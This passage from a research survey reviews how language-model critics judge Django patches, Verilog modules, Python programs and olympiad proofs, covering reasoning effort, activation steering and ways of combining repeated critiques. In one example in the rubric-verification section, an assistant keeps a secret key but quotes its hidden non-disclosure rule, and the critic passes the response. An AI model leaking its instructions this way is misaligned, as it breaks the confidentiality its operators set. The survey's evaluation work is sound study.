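| Sonnet 5.5 | Low to medium | 3 | +1 | $0.12 |
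| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium to high | 6 | 0 | $0.30 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low to medium | 8 | +5 | $0.02 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium to high | 7 | −3 | $0.05 |

Opus made almost all of its gains by medium effort, while the smaller models continued to improve beyond it. Checking followed a similar pattern. Opus typically made three tool calls at low effort and four at both medium and high, while Haiku made three at low, four at medium, and between seven and eight at high. At low effort, Opus did no thinking in 18 reviews and accepted the patch in all of them, although six of those patches were wrong.

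Haiku at high effort rejected 27 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus at medium effort, at about 8% of the cost. It also rejected four correct patches, while Opus rejected two. Haiku twice failed to give a usable verdict, which the study counts as a rejection. With only 90 patches, the difference in overall accuracy between the two settings is too uncertain to say whether Haiku is as good.

No setting would be enough to protect a codebase, since even the best accepted 45% of the wrong patches. About 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, accepting only the patches that Opus approves at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83.3% to 91.2%.

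### Why the reviewers accepted wrong patches

Shen and colleagues also checked whether the reviews identified the known defects. Of the 205 rejections of wrong patches, 146 named the defect that made the patch wrong and 23 described it in part. The share of wrong patches rejected for the known defect rose from 22% at low effort to 40% at high effort for Opus, from 24% to 40% for Sonnet, and from 16% to 31% for Haiku.

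In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the critic described the known defect but decided that it was not a reason to reject the patch. More effort may therefore help partly by changing that decision, and clearer instructions about what counts as a serious defect might help too. However, Claude models compared the feedback with the known defects, and no person checked their work.

The reviewer may sometimes have been right to let the defect pass, because the stronger tests come from the official fix, which can include behaviour not requested in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 32 of the 55 wrong patches had failed a test of such unrequested behaviour, and that only six had failed a test of behaviour the issue clearly required. Another 14 were unclear, and three had no failing test to assess.

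The most serious limit on the study's findings is their dependence on 32 disputed patches, which account for more than half of each model's improvement from low to high effort. Without these patches, the experiment no longer shows that high effort is more accurate than low effort, or that medium is nearly as accurate as high, for any model. Opus's false acceptance rate is still 22 percentage points lower at high effort than at low, but with only 23 wrong patches left, the margin of error includes zero.

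Memorization of the official fixes is another complication, because the issues are old and public. Shen and colleagues showed Opus only the text of each issue. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced every changed line of the official fix that was not already in the text. Opus accepted wrong patches more often when it had memorized the whole fix. At high effort, it accepted 57% of these patches, compared with 31% where it had memorized only part of the fix. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the memorized fix, or these issues may have been harder to review.

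The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan for Opus before the main reviews began. The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory. The researchers predicted that Opus at medium effort would accept at most 15 percentage points more wrong patches than at high effort, and it did. They also predicted that medium effort would cost at least 30% less, but the saving was 20%. Using corrected labels was a departure from the plan. Under the original labels, Opus's false acceptance rate was 72% at low effort and 55% at both medium and high, so the main conclusion about Opus does not depend on the correction.

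Shen develops Trust My Bot, software that uses a model to review code before developers merge it, and Zhang is a member of the project. They therefore have an interest in the subject, although finding that every setting accepts nearly half or more of the wrong patches would not help promote such software. The patches all come from one codebase, so the best setting for another could be different.

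### Recovering from errors in the reasoning

Longer thinking helps only if the model detects errors in its own reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in four open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters by inserting an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's chain of thought and letting the model continue.

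The three DeepSeek models rarely corrected the mistake openly, doing so in fewer than 6% of cases on school mathematics problems. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, they gave the right final answer even though the chain of thought had ended with a wrong one. Phan and colleagues call this a hidden critique ability. The same thing happened on newly written problems, so the models were not just remembering published answers. It also happened when the researchers hid the question, so the models could not have solved the problem again from scratch.

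The researchers then looked for this ability in the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations in ordinary correct runs from those in runs where the model had silently recovered. The result is a "critique vector", *v*. To strengthen or weaken the ability, they added a multiple of this vector while the model was running:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

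where *h* is the original activation and *α* sets the strength. With *α* = 1, the models located about 5% more of the errors on ProcessBench. A negative *α* made them worse. The stronger setting sometimes led a model to reject correct solutions, so it had a cost in false alarms as well.

A simpler way to make a model reconsider is to add "Wait" whenever it is about to end its reasoning. This helped all four models recover from inserted errors, and adding the critique vector helped further. On the school mathematics problems, the vector alone raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 77% to nearly 90%.

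Telling a model to continue reasoning does not guarantee a useful check. In one published example, a model had to find the error in a calculation that gave 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. It approved the sum, rechecked it for mistakes, and approved it again. With the critique vector, it found that the sum was 29.

Models may also recover more easily from inserted mistakes than from their own. When Phan and colleagues did not alter the reasoning, the models reached a right answer after a wrong conclusion in at most 1.9% of all cases. The vector also helped only slightly on ordinary mathematics problems.

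### A second review in the same session

A user can also ask for a second review after reading the first. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether this helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions:

| Review | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
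| Once, in the session that produced the work | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Twice, in the session that produced the work | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| In a new session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| In a new session, with only the finished work | 31.5% | 27.1% |

A second review in the same session had lower precision and recall than a single review. Both produced about 5.5 complaints per item, but fewer of the second review's complaints matched a planted error. Song suggests that the earlier conversation anchors the model to its first judgement.

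The evidence that a second review does harm is weak. In the first run of the experiment, the difference in F1 score between one review and two was not statistically significant. Song also excluded one of the three runs of the single review because the records might not have been genuine model output. All the precision figures are probably too low, since an automatic matcher counted every reported error that had not been planted as false, even if it was real.

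The clearest result is that reviewing only the finished work in a new session gave a higher F1 score than reviewing it a second time in the original session. Even this comparison is flawed, because the model wrote its reviews in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the original ones. A review in a new session was not reliably better than a single review in the original session.

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compares thinking longer at first with checking again later, in models that solve problems rather than in critics. A longer initial attempt gave the most improvement for the compute on both main benchmarks. Asking a model to verify its answer worked better than simply letting it continue.

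## Invented defects, invented requirements and nitpicks

The Claude models that reviewed Django patches accepted many wrong patches but rejected few correct ones. On other tasks, critics reject a large share of sound work. Most of these false alarms are more serious than nitpicks. Typically the critic misapplies a rule, reports a fault that does not exist or adds a requirement that nobody stated. Reasoning before the verdict can prevent many false alarms, but it also makes some models miss more flaws.

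### Hardware reviewers that reject correct designs

RTLReviewBench, Mahmud's hardware-review benchmark from November 2026, contains 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair has a correct and a buggy version of the same design. Language models produced 97 of the buggy modules by accident, and engineers inserted the faults in the other 17. Mahmud ran every module in a simulator to confirm that the correct versions passed their tests and the buggy ones failed.

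A reviewer saw the specification and one module at a time. It could not run the code, and it gave a verdict followed by a short reason. Mahmud tested 12 models, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without extended thinking as two:

| Model | Hidden reasoning | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | Yes | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 3.5% | 1.8% |
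| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 26.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 2.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1.8% | 58.8% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false rejection rates ranged from about 2% to 59%. In total, the models rejected a correct module 325 times and missed a bug 59 times.

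At these rates, if one design in ten is buggy, about 86% of Haiku's rejections would be correct, compared with 27% of GPT-5.4's, although both models miss the same share of bugs. The models' stated confidence would not always help separate correct rejections from wrong ones. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules and misjudged a fifth of them.

### What the false alarms claim

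Mahmud read the rejections of correct modules and found three recurring causes: misapplied Verilog rules, invented requirements for things such as timing and resets, and objections to legal constructs from SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog.

One rejected module was a multiplier that shifted a 4-bit number to the left and stored the result in an 8-bit variable. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it with a stated confidence of 98%, claiming that the shift would cut the result to four bits. In Verilog, however, the 8-bit destination widens this calculation to eight bits, so shifting 1111 (15 in decimal) by three places gives 1111000 (120). Gemini traced the circuit correctly apart from its mistaken rule, under which the result would be 1000 (8) and the multiplier would be broken.

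Of GPT-4.1 mini's 61 false rejections, 27 concerned matters such as bit widths, encodings and port sizes, 22 concerned timing or resets, and nine were mostly objections to dialect. In the other three, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict.

All 12 models were right to reject one supposedly correct module. Its output differed in one cell from the specification's table of required outputs, but the official tests accepted the mismatch.

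Invented faults are also common in reviews of ordinary software. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models from 2024 and 2025 more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. The models had to decide, without running anything, whether a program did what its description required. Jin and Chen then sorted the main reasons that the models gave for rejecting correct programs:

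| Reason for rejecting a correct program | Share of 4,190 reasons |
|---|---|
| Faulty logic, often with no example of a failure | 48.2% |
| A requirement that the description does not contain | 14.1% |
| A boundary error, such as < where ≤ is needed | 13.2% |
| A misreading of the description | 11.7% |
| Everything else, including style and speed | 12.8% |

Complaints about style and speed were rare, so telling these models to ignore nitpicks would have removed few of the false alarms.

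Critics that can test their suspicions raise different kinds of false alarms. In the patch reviews by Shen and colleagues, the critics could run the code, and they rejected correct patches 27 times. Only one of these rejections described a defect that does not occur. Another 18 described a real defect that the official fix shares, and five described a real defect outside the scope of the issue. Although models classified the rejections and no person checked the results, they suggest that most of the complaints were true but did not justify a rejection.

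*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorts developers' replies to review comments from coding agents. Developers explained that the code was intentional in 112 discussions and called the suggestion incorrect in 67. The agent had made an outright fabrication about the code in only four of those 67.

Missing information can cause false alarms too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines 934 cases in which a model wrongly rejected another model's correct work. In one condition, the evidence included excerpts that did not show which option they described, and about 60% of the critic's stated reasons were that it could not tell what an excerpt referred to. Labelling the excerpts eliminated this reason, and false alarms fell from 592 to 342. In about half of the remaining cases, the critic treated an unconfirmed claim as false.

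### Reasoning before the verdict

Models in RTLReviewBench normally have to give their verdict before their reason. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, labelled a module "correct" and then explained that it computed XOR when the specification required its inverse, XNOR.

Mahmud tried a prompt that put the reason before the verdict and also told the model to trace the signals step by step. This resolved all 15 contradictions correctly. It also raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 by 11 to 16 percentage points. To separate the two changes, Mahmud tested these three models with each change alone. Their average accuracy was:

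| | No instruction to trace | Instruction to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict before reason | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| Reason before verdict | 81.4% | 86.7% |

The tracing instruction improved accuracy only when the model traced the signals before giving its verdict. When the verdict came first, the instruction just tripled the length of the output. A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning that follows the verdict cannot change it.

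The new order increased false acceptances for two of the models. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. GPT-4.1 mini's false rejection rate fell from 53.5% to 18.4%, while its false acceptance rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. Part of their improvement therefore came from judging more leniently. Gemma 4's false rejection rate fell from 38.6% to 15.8%, while its false acceptance rate stayed at 3.5%.

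Models that already reasoned at length changed little. Extended thinking also left Haiku 5.5's accuracy at 97.4%, but with only six errors in 228 reviews, it had little room to improve. All five models with hidden reasoning had false rejection rates below 16%, while the other models' rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. These models differ in many other ways. The change in order is better evidence that reasoning reduces false alarms, because it compares each model with itself.

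Sampling five answers and taking a majority vote did not help the three models Mahmud tried it on. All five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, so most errors were consistent. Showing models both versions of a design helped most of them choose the correct one. But Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice in 20 of 114 pairs when Mahmud swapped the order of the two versions. A real reviewer also rarely has a correct version for comparison.

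More reasoning can also make a critic too lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small models that grade answers to mathematics problems. On a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.0% with a limit of 10 tokens per judgement to 85.5% with a limit of 8,192. With the higher limit, it followed partly correct working and ended up accepting the wrong answer. Other small models gained from longer reasoning on tasks such as working out what a pronoun refers to. A critic therefore needs to check the answer independently, which a longer commentary on the answer's own steps may not do.

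### Correct rejections with false reasons

Mahmud audited all 1,309 correct detections to find out how often critics rejected buggy modules for the right reason. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each explanation with the real defect, Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models had labelled false.

Overall, 94% of the detections cited the real defect. The models labelled 50 explanations as false claims, and the human check confirmed 48 of these labels. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to identify any defect. Every explanation from Gemini 3.1 Pro and from Haiku 5.5 without extended thinking was right, but GPT-4.1 made a false claim in nine of its 112 detections.

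One buggy module used a reset that took effect immediately, although the specification required every change to wait for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, but for assigning an output in a way that SystemVerilog allows. Neither mentioned the reset. An engineer who followed their advice would have rewritten a legal line without fixing the bug.

Each judge rated explanations from its own developer's models more favourably, by up to nine percentage points for Sonnet 4.6. The tie-breaking model and the human check reduce this problem, but the person reviewed only a sample of the explanations labelled correct.

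Jin and Chen found that when GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy Python program, it described the symptom accurately in at least 94% of cases on each of three test sets, but identified the right type of bug in only 58% to 71%. A developer could confirm that such a program fails but still look for the cause in the wrong place. GPT-4o was also the judge in this comparison, so the figures are less certain than Mahmud's.

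### Prompts that ask for explanations and fixes

Developers often ask a critic to explain its verdict and propose a correction, partly in the hope that it will think more carefully. Jin and Chen tested this with three prompts. One asked only for a verdict, another added an explanation, and the fullest also asked for corrected code if the verdict was negative. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the false rejection rates were:

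| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

The fullest prompt increased false rejections for every model on all three test sets, compared with asking for a verdict alone. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects and reduced Mistral's false rejections on every set. Some critics also missed fewer bugs with the richer prompts. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate on HumanEval fell from 2.4% to zero, but a critic that rejects nearly three quarters of correct programs would be of little use.

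These results do not contradict Mahmud's, because all three prompts asked for the verdict first. The explanation therefore could not inform the verdict, but the request for a fix may have suggested that the code needed fixing. In 93% of the cases where GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, the model rejected code that the explanation described as acceptable.

Some of the rejections counted as false may be justified, because the descriptions are short and, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a reference program may implement only one of several reasonable readings.

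They also used the proposed fixes to filter out false alarms, by running the original program and the critic's corrected version on the same tests. If the original passes and the corrected version either behaves identically or breaks something, the filter overturns the rejection. If only the corrected version passes, the rejection stands. Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, and the false acceptance rate rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model on any test set.

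This gain depends heavily on the tests. The filter used the benchmark's tests, which the correct programs pass by design, and extra tests written by GPT-4o. A team that already had tests this good could run them without using a critic.

### Optional conditions that become requirements

Models also invent requirements when the actual requirements are written out in full. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labelled items. Each item paired one specific requirement with a research report or the record of a coding agent's work, and the model had to decide whether the work met the requirement.

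Peng and colleagues read the mistakes of the strongest models and found two main kinds. In "requirement expansion", the critic demands something that the requirement does not mention, such as particular wording or an explanation. In "partial satisfaction", it accepts work that meets only part of the requirement. For example, an assistant that must not reveal its hidden instructions refused to disclose a secret key but quoted the hidden rule that forbade disclosing it. The critic passed the response because the key was safe.

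The same model can be strict on one task and lenient on another. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory or enforced conditions that did not apply. It was still the most accurate model on these records, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet requirements) of 89.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient, while Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting.

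A prompt that corrects one critic's leniency can make another reject too much. Peng and colleagues also compared their standard prompt with a strict one, which required explicit and complete satisfaction, and a flexible one, which accepted equivalent wording. On coding records, the strict prompt raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 percentage points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2.

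### Changing strictness inside the model

Strictness can also be adjusted without changing the prompt. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, worked with critics that write a paragraph about each step of a mathematical solution. They noticed that Qwen3-8B often seemed to write a paragraph to justify a decision it had already made. It repeated the faulty calculation when it wrongly accepted a step, and often presented a point of style as an error when it wrongly rejected one.

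They therefore looked for the decision in the model's activations at the paragraph break just before each comment. For solutions with a known error, they had the critic write 16 critiques and kept the cases where it caught the error in some critiques and accepted the whole solution in others. The strictness vector is the difference between the two average activations:

*d*<sub>strict</sub> = average before correct rejections − average before false acceptances.

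They built a leniency vector in the same way from correct solutions, by subtracting the average before false rejections from the average before correct acceptances. While the critic was running, they added a multiple *α* of one vector *d* to the activation *h* at each paragraph break:

*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ × (*h* + *αd*) / ‖*h* + *αd*‖.

The bars denote a vector's length, so the formula changes the activation's direction but not its length. This resembles the critique vector of Phan and colleagues but targets the choice between accepting and rejecting a step.

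On competition problems from ProcessBench, the best setting of the strictness vector reduced acceptances of flawed solutions by 33.3%, and the best setting of the leniency vector reduced rejections of correct solutions by 56.5%. In one case, the original critic rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because it was unclear which side was the length. With the leniency vector, the critic confirmed that 4 × 5 = 20.

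Applying one vector to every solution reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed VerifySteer, which uses a small classifier to estimate from the model's activations whether a solution is correct. It makes the critic stricter if the solution is probably wrong and more lenient if it is probably right, and it doesn't adjust the critic if the estimate is uncertain. It also skips paragraph breaks where the activation already points in the desired direction.

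On the difficult proofs and problems in Hard2Verify, VerifySteer helped FARE-20B, a model trained as a critic, find more errors while rejecting fewer correct solutions. FARE-20B located the first error in 37.3% of flawed solutions, up from 28.5%, and its false rejection rate fell from 23.8% to 19.0%. On ProcessBench, VerifySteer raised the F1 score of Qwen3-8B from 69.9 to 72.3, about the same as a vote over four critiques, while using a quarter of the compute. The classifier is a simple verifier, so some of this gain comes from a second judgement of the solution. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models do not have.

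### Why patch reviewers make the opposite mistake

The choice of models cannot fully explain the contrast between RTLReviewBench and the patch reviews by Shen and colleagues, because Haiku 5.5 took part in both studies:

| | Hardware modules | Django patches |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | Failed the ordinary tests | Passed the ordinary tests but, in most cases, failed stronger ones |
| Tools | None | Could read files, run commands and write tests |
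| Instruction | Do not assume that valid syntax means correct code | Reject only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters |
| Haiku 5.5, false acceptance rate | 3% to 4% | 51% to 78% |
| Haiku 5.5, false rejection rate | 2% | 6% to 20% |

Haiku's false acceptance and false rejection rates were both higher with patches. Greater leniency alone should have raised false acceptances and lowered false rejections, so the patches must also have been harder to judge or their labels less reliable.

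The bugs' subtlety is a plausible reason, since ordinary tests had already removed the patches with obvious failures. In Mahmud's comparison of real and artificial bugs, reviewers missed the real ones about three times as often, a difference of about four percentage points, while their false rejection rate hardly changed, at 22% and 21%. Subtler bugs can therefore raise false acceptance without affecting false rejection, but this increase is far too small to account for the results on patches. Shen and colleagues did not compare subtle patches with obvious ones.

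Critics may also accept subtle errors because they adopt the answer's assumptions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, for every pair of models, accepting a wrong answer was more common than inventing an objection to a right one. In 89% to 100% of the false acceptances on visual puzzles where a solver must infer a rule, the judge checked the solver's worked examples but never tested the rule on the remaining grid.

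Neither the hardware study nor the patch study varied access to tools. Running code should help a critic discard invented defects, and Jin and Chen's filter shows that test results can overturn many false rejections. But even without tools, Haiku rejected very few correct hardware modules, so a low false rejection rate doesn't always require them.

The wording of the prompt could also matter. The patch reviewers had a reason to let doubtful defects pass, and they often accepted a patch while describing its known defect. Jin and Chen show that instructions can substantially change a critic's strictness, as do Peng and colleagues. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that agents designed to find every hidden issue can produce many spurious findings. But nobody has given the hardware reviewers the more lenient instruction or the patch reviewers the stricter one.

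Both studies tested their labels. Mahmud removed six pairs in which the "buggy" module failed only because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for 59 of the 118 missed bugs in the original 120 pairs, so half of the apparent false acceptances came from bad labels. Without the 32 disputed patches, the false acceptance rates in the patch study range from 35% to 74%, still much higher than the false rejection rates.

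Strict labels therefore explain part of the leniency towards patches, but probably not all of it. Of the six patches that clearly violated the issue, Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted one and Haiku accepted two. If those patches are typical of clear violations, the reviewers are much better than their overall scores suggest, but six cases are too few to tell.

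## Combining many independent critiques of the same answer

A critic that misses a flaw on one reading may find it on another, so a developer can sample several critiques of the same answer and combine their verdicts instead of asking for one longer critique. The rule for combining them matters as much as their number, because different rules applied to the same critiques can make the critic very strict or very lenient.

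### Three rules for combining verdicts

Majority voting rejects an answer if more than half of the critiques report a flaw. Pessimistic aggregation rejects it if even one does. For example, DeepSeekMath-V2's search stopped early only when a proof passed all 64 critiques. Score averaging rejects an answer if the mean of the critiques' numerical scores falls below a threshold.

Suppose that *n* critiques are independent, and that each one catches a flaw with probability *p* and falsely flags a sound answer with probability *q*. All *n* critiques miss the flaw with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so pessimistic aggregation gives

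recall = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

false rejection rate = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A rule that rejects an answer after at least *m* flags has a recall equal to the sum of C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> for *i* from *m* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* critiques out of *n*. Replacing *p* with *q* gives its false rejection rate. With *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.05 and *n* = 9, the results are:

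| Rule | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers rejected | Precision if one answer in ten is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single critique | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| At least 1 flag in 9 (pessimistic) | 96% | 37% | 22% |
| At least 2 flags in 9 | 80% | 7% | 56% |
| At least 3 flags in 9 | 54% | 0.8% | 88% |
| At least 5 flags in 9 (majority) | 10% | 0.003% | over 99% |

Majority voting catches fewer flaws than a single critique here, because each critique is more likely to miss the flaw than to find it, and voting amplifies the more likely outcome. If *p* were 0.7, the same vote would catch 90% of the flawed answers. Pessimistic aggregation suits flaws that a critic seldom notices, but it rejects more than a third of the sound answers. Requiring two flags avoids most of these false rejections in this example.

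### Why repeated critiques add less than the formulas predict

Critiques of the same answer by the same model tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose a critic catches half of all flaws with probability 0.6 and never catches the other half. Its average *p* is still 0.3, but nine critiques with pessimistic aggregation catch 50% of the flawed answers, instead of the 96% they would catch if they were independent. Three critiques already catch 47%, so the other six add only about 3 percentage points. Majority voting over the nine critiques catches 37%, compared with 30% for a single critique.

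False alarms can repeat in the same way. If the critic always rejects the same 5% of sound answers and never rejects the others, running it nine times rejects no more sound answers than running it once. To choose a rule for combining critiques, a developer therefore needs to know how much the verdicts on a single answer vary, as well as the average rates.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) models repeated checks by giving each answer its own probability of passing. Checks of the same answer are independent only given that probability. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of catching flaw *i* in one reading, then pessimistic recall, the expected share of flaws caught by at least one of *n* readings, is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> over all the flaws. It can't exceed the share of flaws that the critic can detect, however many readings are added.

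If the eight readings in Dong's test on short Python functions had been independent, their combined recall would have been about 60%, twice the actual figure. In the hardware reviews, repeated verdicts were nearly always the same, so voting could help even less.

### Pessimistic verification of proofs

Huang and colleagues tested pessimistic aggregation on mathematical proofs in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their main test was IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded solutions to olympiad problems. Majority voting hardly changed the results at any number of critiques, while pessimistic aggregation improved them steadily. They compared three versions of the method:

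- **Simple:** the critic reads the whole proof *n* times.
- **Vertical:** the program splits the proof into chunks of a few lines, and the critic concentrates on one chunk in each review.
- **Progressive:** the critic reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. Checking stops after any round that finds an error, so *n* rounds need at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 reviews.

The vertical version uses as much compute on a proof with an obvious error as on one with a subtle error. The progressive version rejects proofs with obvious errors early and closely checks only those that remain. It gave the best results for the compute it used on all three of the paper's test sets. With GPT-5-mini, the simple and progressive versions also improved results more per token than raising the reasoning effort did.

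On a 300-proof subset of IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5-mini had these results:

| | One review | Progressive, up to seven reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs caught | about 68% | 84.2% |
| Sound proofs rejected | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Balanced F1 | 0.780 | 0.849 |

On the full set of 1,000 proofs, balanced F1, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of sound proofs accepted, rose from 0.768 to 0.833. Seven independent reviews with the single review's error rates would have caught nearly every flawed proof and rejected about 43% of the sound ones. The comparison is rough because most of the seven reviews concentrate on one part of the proof, but it suggests that overlap between the reviews limited both how many flawed proofs they caught and how many sound ones they rejected.

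Most models accepted a similar share of the sound proofs and differed mainly in how many errors they found. Weaker models tended to gain more from the progressive method but also rejected more sound proofs. The audit in which Huang and colleagues checked such rejections covered four models:

| Critic | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor point | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
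| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms pointed to real critical errors, so its true false rejection rate may be about half the 14.3% in the earlier table. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, more critiques mostly meant more chances to reject a sound proof for a nonsensical reason. Pessimistic aggregation therefore works best with a critic whose complaints are usually true. OSVerify, the method of Nie and colleagues, checks each complaint before counting it. A weakness of the audit is that Huang and colleagues were judging rejections made by their own method.

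They also used the critics to help Gemini 3 Pro Preview solve the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote a proof, then revised it until the critic accepted it:

| Method | Score out of 42 | Tokens, weighted by price |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 13 | 129,000 |
| Simple, 12 reviews | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressive, four rounds | 22 | 985,000 |

The progressive method scored higher than the simple one with about three quarters as many tokens, but it still used nearly eight times as many as writing a proof without a critic. Most of its gain came from one problem, on which the score rose from 0 to 7. On another, the score fell from 6 to 4. The test used only six problems, too few to measure how large the benefit is.

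### Rewriting a proof before checking it

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to divide a proof by its logic rather than by line count, which can separate a claim from the assumptions it needs. A model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. It then checks each block separately, assuming that the earlier results the block uses are correct. A final call, the calibrator, reads all the complaints and decides which ones count, with a strictness that the user sets. The whole procedure runs *k* times, and the results are combined by pessimistic aggregation.

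In one olympiad solution, an earlier result showed only that a set could not contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treated it as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The rewritten version put the earlier result next to the lemma's argument, and the critic flagged the discrepancy.

Barkallah and colleagues compared the block method with an ordinary critic that reads the whole proof. Each additional run can add complaints but not remove them, so recall tends to rise and precision to fall. On Hard2Verify, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, but the block method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. When they counted whole proofs instead of steps, the block method had much higher recall but not consistently higher precision.

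A harder test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. The block method found more of these errors than the ordinary critic and made fewer complaints that matched none of them. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors and made several unmatched complaints per paper. Some of those complaints may be right, because the authors had listed only the mistakes they knew about.

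The third test used GPT-5.5 at high effort on 16 proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A complaint counted only if it gave the right reason. In a single run, the block method had 66% recall and 77% precision, compared with 54% and 76% for the ordinary critic. More runs raised the block method's recall only to 71%, or about one more error found, while the ordinary critic's recall hardly changed. Barkallah and colleagues reused one rewritten version of each proof in all the block method's runs to save money, which may have made those runs more alike.

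Making many small checks does not by itself produce the gain. On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues also had the critic judge each original step in a separate call, with the full solution in view. This made the critic more cautious, and it needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall of one ordinary reading. On ProcessBench, by contrast, judging steps separately had improved several reasoning models. Without the calibrator, every complaint about a block counted as a real error, and the method did worse than the ordinary critic.

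### Averaging scores and filtering judgements

A score carries more information than a yes or no because it can separate a serious problem from a slight one. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a critic with 27 billion parameters that compares answers to general questions. For each question, it writes its own criteria, critiques the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 when the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

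When the critic runs, they sample several judgements and add up the scores, which ranks the answers in the same order as averaging. They also shuffle the answers before each judgement, so that the critic does not always favour the same position. An invented example shows how the result can differ from a vote:

| Judgement | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
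| Total | 21 | 17 |

Answer B wins a majority vote by two to one, but A has the higher total. The total is a better guide than the vote if B really has the fatal flaw reported only in the third judgement, and a worse one if it doesn't.

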